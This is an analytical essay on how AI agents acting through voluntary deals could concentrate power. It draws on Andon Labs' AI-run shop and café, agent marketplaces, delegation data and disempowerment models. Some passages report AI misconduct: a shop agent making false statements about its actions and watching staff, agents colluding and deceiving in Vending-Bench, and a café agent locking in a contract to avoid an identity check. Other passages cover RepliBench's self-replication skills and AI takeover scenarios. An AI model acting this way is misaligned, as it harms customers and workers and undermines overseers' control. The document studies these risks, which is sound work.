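In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue instead that, to keep humans safe, the law should let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They reason that if an AI system has its own goals and people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, each side may do best by attacking first.

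Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 10 to each side and a first strike is worth 12 to the side that makes it. Each side has a reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. If they can trade, and trade adds 5 to the value of peace for each, making it worth 15, neither gains by striking. But they will trade only if each can rely on the other to deliver, which enforceable contracts make possible.

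The argument depends on people continuing to have something that AI systems would buy. It also requires letting AI systems accumulate contracts in their own names, which they cannot do now. An AI system with contract rights could buy decision rights without needing a human owner to hold them legally.

A system might also get similar powers through company law. In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could found a limited liability company, write into its rules that it must follow a program's output, and then resign as its last member. The company is a legal person and would go on signing contracts according to that output. But many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

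### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, and gave Luna a budget of $100,000, internet access and a corporate card. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they expect AI-run businesses to come anyway and would "rather be the ones running it first", with every interaction monitored.

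Luna had wide discretion. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. About a hundred people answered its job advertisements, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026). News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), which draws on the company's own posts, says Luna held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each and turned down science students who had no retail experience. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own words, mentions consignment deals, under which a shop pays a supplier only after it sells the goods. Luna also applied for a loan, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

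None of this gave Luna a legal right. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority describes the arrangement well.

| Matter | What Luna did | Who held the formal right |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Nothing | Andon Labs, which signed it |
| Stock, prices and hours | Chose them | Andon Labs, which owns the shop |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and selected | Andon Labs, which employs the staff |
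| Dismissal | Recommended it when asked to review the case | Andon Labs, whose staff carried it out |
| Shifts | Drew up and changed the schedule | Andon Labs, which makes sure that staff still get paid |

Luna used little of its authority in the dismissal case. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. News Anyway reports that when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late in July, Luna recorded that there was no issue. By then it was running on a newer model.

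Luna also made false statements about its actions, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of incidents. Two weeks after opening the shop, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using an oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded (Willison, 2026).

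People disagree about how much the agents decide. Fortune (2026) describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers and says that a lead agent, with other agents under it, recruited a barista by itself. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) came away thinking that people had to approve everything. A clerk at the shop said it was almost as if he ran the place and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back room because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna's authority over the staff depends on their cooperation and on Andon Labs, which could end the experiment at any time.

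Andon Labs now offers the same system, called Pion, to other businesses. Owners hand over email, telephone, banking and a browser to a set of agents that run continuously. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list. If it succeeds, Andon Labs will be in the position of the company in the house, with copies of one system making decisions for many owners who each signed up separately.

### Agents that bargain for people

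An agent that runs a shop mostly deals with people. When both sides of a deal use agents, the side with the better agent may get better terms.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and other researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for services such as restaurant meals, and business agents make offers. One set of experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the most efficient result when the program showed them the most suitable businesses, but did much worse when they had to search among many. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering something better. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may consider more offers before accepting one.

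This bias matters for concentration because a large company can pay to answer faster. Customers choose their agents freely, and each agent accepts a deal that suits its customer well enough. But trade goes to whichever business answers first, and agents may never consider a rival's better product.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a market with real goods among its own staff in April 2026. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* reports that Claude negotiated for 69 employees without any human involvement. The agents completed 186 deals worth $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Some agents clearly did better than others, including on price, but the people they represented could not tell.

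That is more worrying than the price gap, because someone who delegates a decision will take it back to protect herself only if she notices that something is wrong. If a weak agent costs Emil $2 on every deal and he cannot see it, he has no reason to switch, and the owners of stronger agents keep collecting the difference. But the experiment was small, and colleagues selling their old belongings may not care much about a few dollars.

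Agents may also collude at their customers' expense. The same French article describes Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Every model failed when the test appeared in late 2024, but Claude Opus 4 beat the human benchmark in May 2025. In a later version, where several agents compete, Andon Labs found collusion and deception from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards. Anthropic took this into account in training, and Opus 4.8 deceived less. The agents' collusion resembles the cartel that Cowen expected protection agencies to form from their peacekeeping agreements, though much less was at stake in the simulation.

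### How people come to hand over more

Most people start by approving each of an agent's actions and gradually stop, rather than giving it authority in one large contract. Anthropic measured this in early 2026 with records from Claude Code, its tool for programmers. By default, the tool asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval.

| | New users | Experienced users |
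|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

The first row compares people with fewer than 50 sessions to people with about 750, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed, according to the same notes. The longest 0.1% of turns, however, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

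Experienced users approve less and interrupt more, perhaps because they have stopped checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This may be better supervision, because a boss who reads only the ten requests that look odd keeps some formal and some real authority, while one who approves a hundred without reading them keeps only formal authority.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic calls the difference between what models could do alone and what users let them do a *deployment overhang*. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier (2026), describes a steady accumulation of trust but also mentions that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste. Selection could also explain part of the pattern, because people who reach 750 sessions like the tool and may have been more trusting than average from the start.

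The figures also concern programming, where a user can usually undo a mistake, so they do not show that people would hand over a vote or a signature as readily. But many people already delegate programming to agents. For another report, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported average use of 20 hours a week.

All of these are delegations that a user can withdraw with a keystroke, but some of the agents' decisions outlast the delegation. In Stockholm, electricity suppliers and other firms asked Mona for BankID, a Swedish digital identity that only people can have. Vedomosti reports that instead of finding the cheapest supplier, Mona signed a three-year fixed-price contract with Vattenfall because it did not require BankID. The café's owners could dismiss Mona the next day and would still have the contract.

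### Who pays for the computers and who owns them

An agent needs *compute*, meaning time on the computers that run its model. Developers usually charge for it by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. An agent that earned enough to pay for its compute could in principle keep itself running.

Luna is far from that. By September its budget had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, and its revenue was well below the cost of its tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, almost all of the $40,000 drop. Wages, stock and tokens must have cost much more than the remaining $2,500, and sales were low, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills separately. Earlier agents did better. By the end of 2025, the best models ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office at a profit, but they had no lease or staff to pay for.

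Even a profitable agent would only rent its compute. Luna's model belongs to Anthropic and runs on machines owned by Anthropic or a cloud company such as Amazon. The customer pays the bill, and the developer can stop providing the service. In the house, the owners could withdraw their votes from the assistants one at a time, while the company could stop all the assistants at once. Companies today can therefore veto anything an agent does, because they control its compute.

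Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the power to switch it off passes from the developer to the owner of the hardware. If the hardware is a rented server, that owner is a hosting provider who may not know or care what the program does, as long as someone pays.

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on the separate skills an agent would need to rent such a server for itself. The models could already start servers at cloud companies and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. These models are now well out of date, so their technical failures are weak evidence about current ones.

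The identity checks are a more lasting obstacle, because they depend on institutions rather than on an agent's skill. Mona was much more capable than the models in RepliBench and still could not get a BankID. But some companies are removing such obstacles. FF News' *Meow Technologies Introduces Banking for AI Agents* (2026) describes a service that lets an agent complete the application for a business bank account after a single instruction. The account still belongs to a business, so the bank can hold its owner responsible, but that owner may never look at the account.

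### An economy of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and other researchers at Google DeepMind use the term *sandbox economy* for a market in which agents trade mainly with each other. They classify it as intentional if someone designs it, or emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions. It may also be permeable or impermeable, depending on how easily money and goods pass between it and the human economy.

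Permeability, the ease with which value moves between the agent economy and the human economy, determines how far concentration can spread. Suppose agents pay each other for computing time in credits. If nobody can exchange the credits for dollars, an agent that collects nearly all of them controls the computing time in that market and nothing else. If the credits can be exchanged for dollars, the agent's owner can use them to buy shares, leases or votes. Tomašev and colleagues think the agent economy is becoming highly permeable and emerging without anyone deciding to build it. They expect it to make coordination much easier, but also warn that financial crises could spread between the two economies and that inequality could grow, since people with better agents will get better deals.

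One suggestion is to give every user's agent the same amount of a special currency and let the agents bid for resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island by auction, each with an equal number of clamshells. Neither Ada nor Ben would start with an advantage, and if Ada cares most about the boiler and Ben about the garden, each could outbid the other for their priority.

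Starting with equal wealth does not guarantee that agents stay equal as they keep trading. In the yard-sale model, everyone starts with the same wealth and one person ends up with almost all of it. A shared tax prevents this, and the special currency would have to be handed out again at regular intervals, or expire, to have the same effect. The currency also equalises only what agents can spend, so if Ada's agent is a better negotiator than Ben's, she will get more for the same number of clamshells.

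The paper also proposes *mission economies*, which are markets where agents earn rewards for contributing to a shared goal. It further proposes digital credentials that would let an agent prove whom it acts for. Much of this would require institutions that do not exist yet, and the paper does not test it.

### Simulated societies that choose a ruler

Some researchers have put language-model agents together to see whether they would set up a government. The best-known attempt draws on the argument of Thomas Hobbes, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, that people without a government would fear each other so much that they would surrender their rights to an absolute ruler.

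In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave each agent food, land and a desire to survive. Every day, an agent could farm, trade or try to rob another. At first the agents fought constantly. Over time they began to submit to one another in return for safety, until they all recognised a single ruler, and then they mostly lived in peace and traded. Each submission was a voluntary contract in the weak sense used here, since the agent preferred it to being robbed again. Icelandic farmers who followed a strong chieftain had much the same choice.

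The result is weak evidence that voluntary trades can end in a dictator. The models had learned from text that includes Hobbes and many discussions of him, so they may have been reproducing a familiar story. The researchers chose the drives, the scarcity and the possible actions, and a protector is valuable in a world where robbery is easy. An agent in such a simulation also loses nothing real by submitting.

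Later experiments suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had agents play a game in which each decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Before each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could punish low contributors and a group without punishment. Some models kept cooperation high, while others let it decline. Models trained to reason at length often did worse than simpler ones because they tended to rely on others' contributions. The game also tested punishment by equals, which is very different from submitting to a ruler.

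In *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), agents with personalities and hidden aims debated laws and held elections during invented crises. The researchers measured how often agents put their own power above the public good. This happened less when the agents had a written charter of principles and a mediator to guide their debates, both of which the researchers had imposed. These agents started with institutions that the agents in *Artificial Leviathan* would have had to build, and none of them could permanently sell a vote.

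## What the models imply for AI agents

There is no widely accepted way to measure how much influence people keep once AI agents take part in an organisation's decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose counting decisive coalitions, the groups used earlier to explain how Ada gained control of the house. Their report for RAND, an American policy research institute, draws on *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups decide.

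### Ten managers and one AI service

The model represents how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the smallest ones have, and who belongs to the *minimal* ones, which would stop being decisive if they lost any member. People lose influence when an organisation automates their part in a decision (*human disenfranchisement*) or when AI systems join decisive coalitions (*AI enfranchisement*). Under *AI agenda control*, people still decide, but an AI system shapes the options they see.

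Suppose ten managers vote on a firm's purchases, and each purchase needs six approvals. One by one, the managers hand their approval rights to the same AI service, which casts all its votes the same way. The table counts coalitions of the service and the managers who still vote. The last column assumes that every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely.

| Managers who have handed over | Decisive coalitions | Decisive coalitions without the service | Minimal coalitions | Members in the smallest | Chance that a remaining manager's vote decides |
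|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 386 | 386 | 210 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | 386 | 130 | 210 | 6 | 25% |
| 2 | 200 | 37 | 98 | 5 | 22% |
| 3 | 107 | 8 | 42 | 4 | 16% |
| 4 | 58 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 31 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3% |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

After the fourth handover, the service holds four of the ten approvals and already decides the result in 56 of the 64 ways the other six managers might vote. Those six can approve a purchase against the service's vote only if they all agree. After the fifth handover, the remaining five can no longer approve a purchase without the service, though they can still block one together. The sixth makes the service a dictator, and even the four managers who kept their approvals lose their influence.

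Each handover also leaves the next manager with less to give up. The first manager gives up a vote that decides a quarter of the purchases, while the sixth gives up one that decides 3% of them. If the service saves each of them the same amount of time, the later managers have less reason to refuse, like the flat owners who signed with the management company after Carl.

In the last row, a single minimal coalition decides every purchase. Moon and Boudreaux define the end state as a single minimal coalition that decides all choices, so to reach it the service would also have to collect the approvals for hiring, prices and everything else. This end state need not be a dictatorship, because the coalition can have several members. If every proposal needed the approval of all ten managers, for example, the only minimal coalition would be all ten of them. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore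 a poor measure of how concentrated power is unless we also know their size and members.

The mathematics defines a complete loss of influence and gives a way to judge how close an organisation is to it. It doesn't show that handovers will continue until they reach that point, or that nobody could reverse them. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives informal reasons why people might be unable to reverse them: the AI systems would have to agree to return control, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI systems from many organisations at once would be expensive.

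The first of these reasons applies to transfers but not to delegations. If the managers have only delegated their votes, one withdrawal after the sixth handover ends the dictatorship, and two give the managers back a coalition of their own. If all ten have delegated, ending the dictatorship takes five withdrawals and regaining a coalition takes six. Each manager's right to withdraw is unchanged, but more managers now have to use it.

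The example also assumes that the service decides for itself how to vote. If it asks each manager what he wants and votes accordingly, the managers keep their influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models deployed AI systems this way, as rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Counting human voters can also understate an AI system's influence, because a manager who signs whatever the system recommends still counts as a human voter. Boudreaux therefore suggests tracking how often people override recommendations and how much time they have to decide.

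### Control without a vote

An AI system that drafts motions but cannot vote on them may still determine the result. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agenda setter can have dictatorial power without a vote. The paper's model has an odd number of voters and several rounds. In each round, the agenda setter proposes an alternative to the current policy, and a majority decides whether to adopt it.

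Suppose Ada, Ben and Carl have to choose a cleaning firm for the house, and an AI assistant drafts the motions. The assistant favours a firm its operator owns.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Present firm | Operator's firm | Cheap firm |
| Ben | Operator's firm | Cheap firm | Present firm |
| Carl | Cheap firm | Present firm | Operator's firm |
| Assistant | Operator's firm | Cheap firm | Present firm |

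There are two rounds of voting. If the present firm keeps the contract in the first, the assistant will propose the cheap firm in the second, and Ben and Carl will vote for it. Ada foresees this, so when the assistant proposes the operator's firm in the first round, she votes for it to avoid the cheap one. Ben votes for it because he likes it best. The operator's firm gets the contract, although both Ada and Carl would rather have kept the present one. Carl could promise Ada that he will vote for the present firm in the second round, but he would then want to break the promise.

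This works when, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. The condition fails, for example, when the only question is how much to spend and the house already spends what the middle voter wants, because no proposal can then win a majority. In the standard model of political choices, the condition almost always holds when policies differ in three or more respects.

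The setter also has to know what the voters want. A human chairman may have to guess, but an AI assistant that handles everyone's email might know quite well. The simplest defence is to let the voters propose motions too.

### Competition between firms that delegate

Managers may hand over decisions even if they would rather keep them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. People influence these institutions directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the institutions need their work and thought.

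CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic part of the argument with a hammer manufacturer that doesn't want to dismiss its workers. Suppose the manufacturer and its only rival each earn 10 a year with human managers and workers (the numbers are invented). If one switches to AI systems, it can cut its prices and earn 14, while the other earns 3. If both switch, price competition takes away most of the savings and each earns 8. Each firm earns more by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and earn 8 instead of 10. Each decision is voluntary in the weak sense used here. Customers get cheaper hammers, so the total gain in money may even rise, but neither firm needs its workers' consent for anything afterwards.

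Kulveit told CBS News that something similar could happen to states, which need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army. He compared a state that runs on AI to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because its income doesn't depend on them. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. The citizens in this argument never sell or delegate a decision right. They can still vote, but they lose the leverage of withholding their work and taxes, which is part of what makes a government respect the vote.

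High living standards may hide people's loss of influence. The Decoder's *Study warns* reports that the paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while the economy prospers, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper also predicts that losses in one area will cause losses in others, for example when economic power shapes political decisions.

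The argument explains delegation better than it explains concentration. The two hammer firms could buy their systems from different companies, and nothing in the story gives one party control of both. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) mentions that decisions millions of people used to make may pass to a few companies and models, or that power may diffuse away from people entirely.

### When central control becomes more efficient

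AI may also make it worthwhile for one head office to make decisions that many local managers used to make. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is spread among many people, who can't pass it all on. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, models how AI weakens this argument.

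In one model, a head office and local managers, for example in a chain of cafés, first agree who will own the cafés. Everyone then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbours like to eat, and they bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone, so she keeps more of the return on her effort and works harder. But the cafés may earn more if the head office owns and coordinates them all.

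Suppose a manager's extra effort adds *v* to what she and the head office can earn with her café alone. Coordination with the other cafés raises this to λ*v*. If she worked without the head office, she would get only α*v*. With two managers, the bargaining rule gives her λ*v*/6 under central ownership and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns the café, apart from a term that is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

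λ > 1 + 3α.

Head office always has at least as much reason to work under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If α is 0.2, the condition requires coordination to raise the return on effort by more than 60%.

Hayek's point changes the result. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and the café is useless without it, head office gains nothing from owning a café whose manager has left. The manager should then own the café, because ownership improves her incentives without changing head office's. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI can record much of this knowledge and make it transferable, so the condition above applies again.

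Head office must also be able to use what it knows. If there are *N* managers and it can handle only *K* cafés, a sufficient condition for central ownership is

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With ten managers and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 4.1 if the head office can handle three cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with too many matters to study loses effective control of some of them. A larger *K* weakens that limit on the boss's control.

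Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence in American retailing. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at head office to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Most of this rise happened before modern AI, and it may have other causes, such as cheaper transport.

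Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also identify forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge is hard to record, distant controllers may react too slowly, and the law may require a human to decide. Head office's knowledge could also become transferable, which would help managers run cafés on their own. Even where central ownership is more efficient, the model explains why ten cafés might share a head office but not why all firms should share one, so many efficient chains could still compete with one another.

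### Which mechanisms AI agents could set off

The earlier models describe five ways voluntary deals can concentrate power. An agent's operator, the company that runs it, currently meets more of the conditions for these five than the agent does, mainly because the operator can own things.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Do AI agents or their operators meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Bought votes | Votes that people may sell, and a buyer who can afford a majority | Operators do where votes are for sale, as with company shares and online voting tokens. Most other votes are not for sale. |
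| Traded influence | Two parties with private wishes and an enforceable long-term contract, who cannot pay each other or leave | Rarely. Operators and customers can pay each other in money, and most can leave. |
| Ceded authority | Members who care more about a deal today than about later influence, and have the votes to change the rule | Partly. Users already give up approvals to save time, but they can usually take them back without the agent's consent. |
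| Separate contracts | One buyer, and a refusal that costs more as other people sign | Partly. Refusing an agent may become more expensive, but several operators compete for customers. |
| Accumulated wealth | Repeated trades among the same people with little redistribution, or a lasting advantage in forecasting or patience | Operators may have the advantage. Agents cannot own property, and new savings and new firms dilute any fortune. |

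Refusing to use an AI agent could become harder if other agents favour text written by AI. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli 2026) describes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between similar products or academic papers. The assistants preferred the ones that a language model had described, and did so more strongly than human judges. If agents come to read most job applications, a person who writes her own may be at a disadvantage. Each new user of an agent would then make it a little harder for everyone else to do without one, which is the condition that Genicot and Ray's buyer needs.

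Agents also differ from people in ways that change how fast the mechanisms work.

A person who wants to buy many votes has to find the sellers and bargain with each of them, which may be why few buyers got a majority in the larger groups in Casella and colleagues' laboratory experiments. That result is less reassuring for markets in which AI agents trade, because an operator could send a copy of an agent to every seller at once. Copies can also study every question the votes decide, which a human buyer could not.

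More frequent decisions speed up concentration in the yard-sale model but slow it in the boiler contract. In the yard-sale model with a stake of 1%, Carl would typically need about 40,000 bets to fall from 100 to 13. That would take 110 years at one bet a day, but only four weeks for agents that trade once a minute. If the boiler partners set the temperature every three days instead of every month, each decision would matter less to them compared with the future, so tiny changes in weight would be enough to keep them honest. It would then take about a hundred times as many decisions, and ten times as long, to produce a near-dictator.

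In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital. An AI agent doesn't age or need to eat, but its patience depends on its training and on whoever pays for it. An operator with impatient investors may have to spend its profits or raise prices early. Anesi and Buisseret's proof about groups ceding authority instead requires members who care little about the future. That condition fits a manager focused on short-term deadlines better than it fits an AI agent.

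**Prediction.** In the coin bets, Ada's share of the wealth grew because she forecast better than Ben. If Ben could rent the same forecasting agent as Ada, they would hold the same beliefs and their shares would stop changing. Wealth concentrates in this way when one party has better forecasts than everyone else. A company that sells its best model to anyone who wants it therefore concentrates less wealth in this way than one that keeps the model for its own trading.

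When only one of the two boiler partners could leave, that partner came to hold nearly all the influence, at least for very long periods. An operator with a million customers loses almost nothing by dropping one. A customer who has dismissed the staff who used to do the work may have the right to cancel but no other way to get the work done. Over time, the operator may therefore become the only party that can leave in practice, even if the contract treats both alike.

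### The case against a single ruler

Competition is the most direct reason to doubt that AI agents will concentrate power. If the ten managers use services from ten unrelated companies, no block of votes forms. A second buyer also protected the flat owners from the management company. Meta, Google and OpenAI already compete to sell assistants, and people with suitable hardware can run open-weight models themselves. A service that misused its approvals would lose customers, possibly starting the same day, because each manager can withdraw without asking the others.

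People can also keep control as owners. If AI systems did all the work, ordinary savers could still own the firms and elect their directors, but only while they kept their shares. In the example of Becker's model, impatient Ben spent his savings but still had a wage. If AI took his job too, he would sell about 2% of his capital each year, assuming he values every doubling of his consumption equally. He would own half as much after 33 years, which leaves time for a law or an inheritance to interrupt the decline.

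Letting AI agents make contracts may also be safer than forbidding them to. Salib and Goldstein argued that enforceable contracts give AI systems with their own goals a reason to remain peaceful. A ban might prevent agents from accumulating decision rights, but it would leave such systems with less to gain from cooperation.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment gives people time to see the problem, understand it better and use AI to help solve it, so it may be sensible to leave most of the work until then. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might be over before anyone can react, and the people or systems behind it would resist attempts to stop it. The essay also warns that it could be a grave mistake never to hand control to aligned AI systems, meaning ones whose goals reliably match what people want. For example, if a service approves purchases better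 than the managers would and has no other aims, keeping the managers involved costs money without protecting anyone.

Baronchelli accepts that agents will help to set prices and rules, but he doesn't expect the single sovereign that Hobbes recommended. He thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Nozick expected one protection agency to win each territory because a second-best protector loses to the best one. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI assistants for many tasks. Several can survive because the second-best assistant can still book a good restaurant.

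When agents bargain with each other, though, their relative strength matters again. In Anthropic's market among its staff (which Baronchelli dates to December 2025, not April 2026), the same broken folding bicycle sold for $38 in one run, where the seller had a weaker agent, and $65 in another, where he had a stronger one. If people could see such differences, they would move to the strongest platform, as clients do in Nozick's story. Participants with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, which slows the shift to the strongest platform but leaves them worse off.

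Several platforms may also produce results that look as if one party had chosen them. Baronchelli cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models. In Baronchelli's own experiments, groups of agents developed a strong shared preference for one name over another, although no agent showed that preference when tested alone. A customer who overpays because of such a pattern is harmed much as she would be by a monopolist. But the pattern is only an externality and doesn't make anyone a dictator, because nobody can use it to decide other matters.

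On this evidence, a single agent controlling all decisions looks unlikely in the near future. A few operators holding large blocks of delegated decisions seem much more plausible, and that would be enough for most of the mechanisms to operate. How much this concentration matters depends on whether customers could still take their decisions back.

### Whether people could take the rights back

A manager who stops approving purchases may forget how to judge them. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill come to rely on the agents that do the work, and that when something goes wrong there may be nobody who can fix it.

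*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen to a whole community. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as when one plans to retire. People usually learn both together. What they learn about their own situation benefits only them, but they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to study.

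An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice makes studying less worthwhile. People make better decisions today but add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. As that stock shrinks, studying becomes even less useful, because people need general knowledge to make sense of facts about their own situations. If people readily cut their effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. The paper calls this *knowledge collapse*.

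A much simpler version with invented numbers shows what it could mean for the ten managers. Their firm's stock of knowledge about suppliers starts at 100. The stock shrinks by 20% a year as suppliers change, and the managers add back 20 a year if they all study. Each manager gains half the stock from studying, which is 50 at the start, and the effort offsets 20 of that. So they all study, and the stock stays at 100.

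Now the managers get an AI service that replaces 70% of the benefit of studying. Studying is then worth only 15, so they all stop. If the firm cancels the service after four years, the stock is down to 41 and studying is worth 20.5, just enough for the managers to start again. After five years, the stock is 33 and studying is worth 16. The managers still have the right to cancel, but none of them would then find it worthwhile to relearn the work. If the service had replaced only half of the benefit, studying would still have been worth 25 and the managers would have continued.

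Acemoglu and colleagues similarly find that more accurate advice helps people up to a point, beyond which it harms them in the long run. They consider deliberately making the advice less precise. In their model, better ways of sharing what people learn always help, and they make a collapse in the stock of knowledge less likely. If AI systems can generate some new knowledge, the stock doesn't fall to zero, but the rest of the argument holds as long as this knowledge is not a perfect substitute for people's own.

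The evidence for the model's assumptions is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the website Stack Overflow because they turn to AI tools instead. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with ChatGPT remembered their own arguments less well. But customer service workers at one firm did better with an AI tool that gave them background information. None of these studies tests whether people who have lost a skill could relearn it when they needed to, which is what matters for taking back a decision right. Acemoglu and colleagues' working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

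Losing skills would also weaken people who never cancel. In the boiler contract, doubling a partner's loss from leaving would cut his guaranteed influence from 33% to about 5%. Most customers have no such contract with an AI operator, but they bargain from the same position. The operator only needs to offer them slightly more than they would get without it.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. The ten managers could switch off the service for a week each year and approve the purchases themselves. The first few tests would probably be tedious and slightly expensive. If a test went badly in the third year, the firm would still have a year in which cancelling would work.

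## Whether consent justifies the outcome, and which limits on sale help

Suppose the ten managers wait too long and can no longer do without the AI service. Nobody forced or deceived them, so it isn't obvious that anyone has grounds for complaint. The best-known argument that nobody does is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which also predicted a dominant protection agency in each territory.

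### Just steps from a just start

Nozick holds that whether property is justly distributed depends on how people got it. He sets out three principles. The first covers how someone may acquire a thing that nobody owns, the second covers how owners may transfer things, for example by sale or gift, and the third covers how to correct past violations of the first two. In his view, if everyone got what they have in line with these principles, the distribution is just, however unequal it is.

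Nozick's most famous example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It begins with whatever distribution of money the reader considers fair. A million people then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick argues that if the first distribution was just, so is the second, because each fan was entitled to the 25 cents and chose to give it to Chamberlain. He adds that keeping everyone's share the same would mean constantly interfering with what people do with their own money.

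The same reasoning seems to cover decision rights. Ben and Carl each owned a vote and sold it to Ada, and nobody cheated. If the votes were theirs to sell, Ada's control of the house is just.

### Selling shares in oneself

Nozick extends this reasoning in a story he calls *Demoktesis*, meaning ownership of the people. Some people who want more money decide to sell shares in themselves. They divide control over their lives into separate rights, such as the right to choose their occupation or to decide which drugs they take. They keep some and offer the rest for sale.

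In Nozick's example, hardly anyone sells himself completely, but a single buyer or a small group acquires everything that some people have put up for sale. Nozick accepts that these people are heavily dominated. He says that this domination, though some find it intolerable, is not unjust, because it came about through voluntary exchanges from a start that was not unjust.

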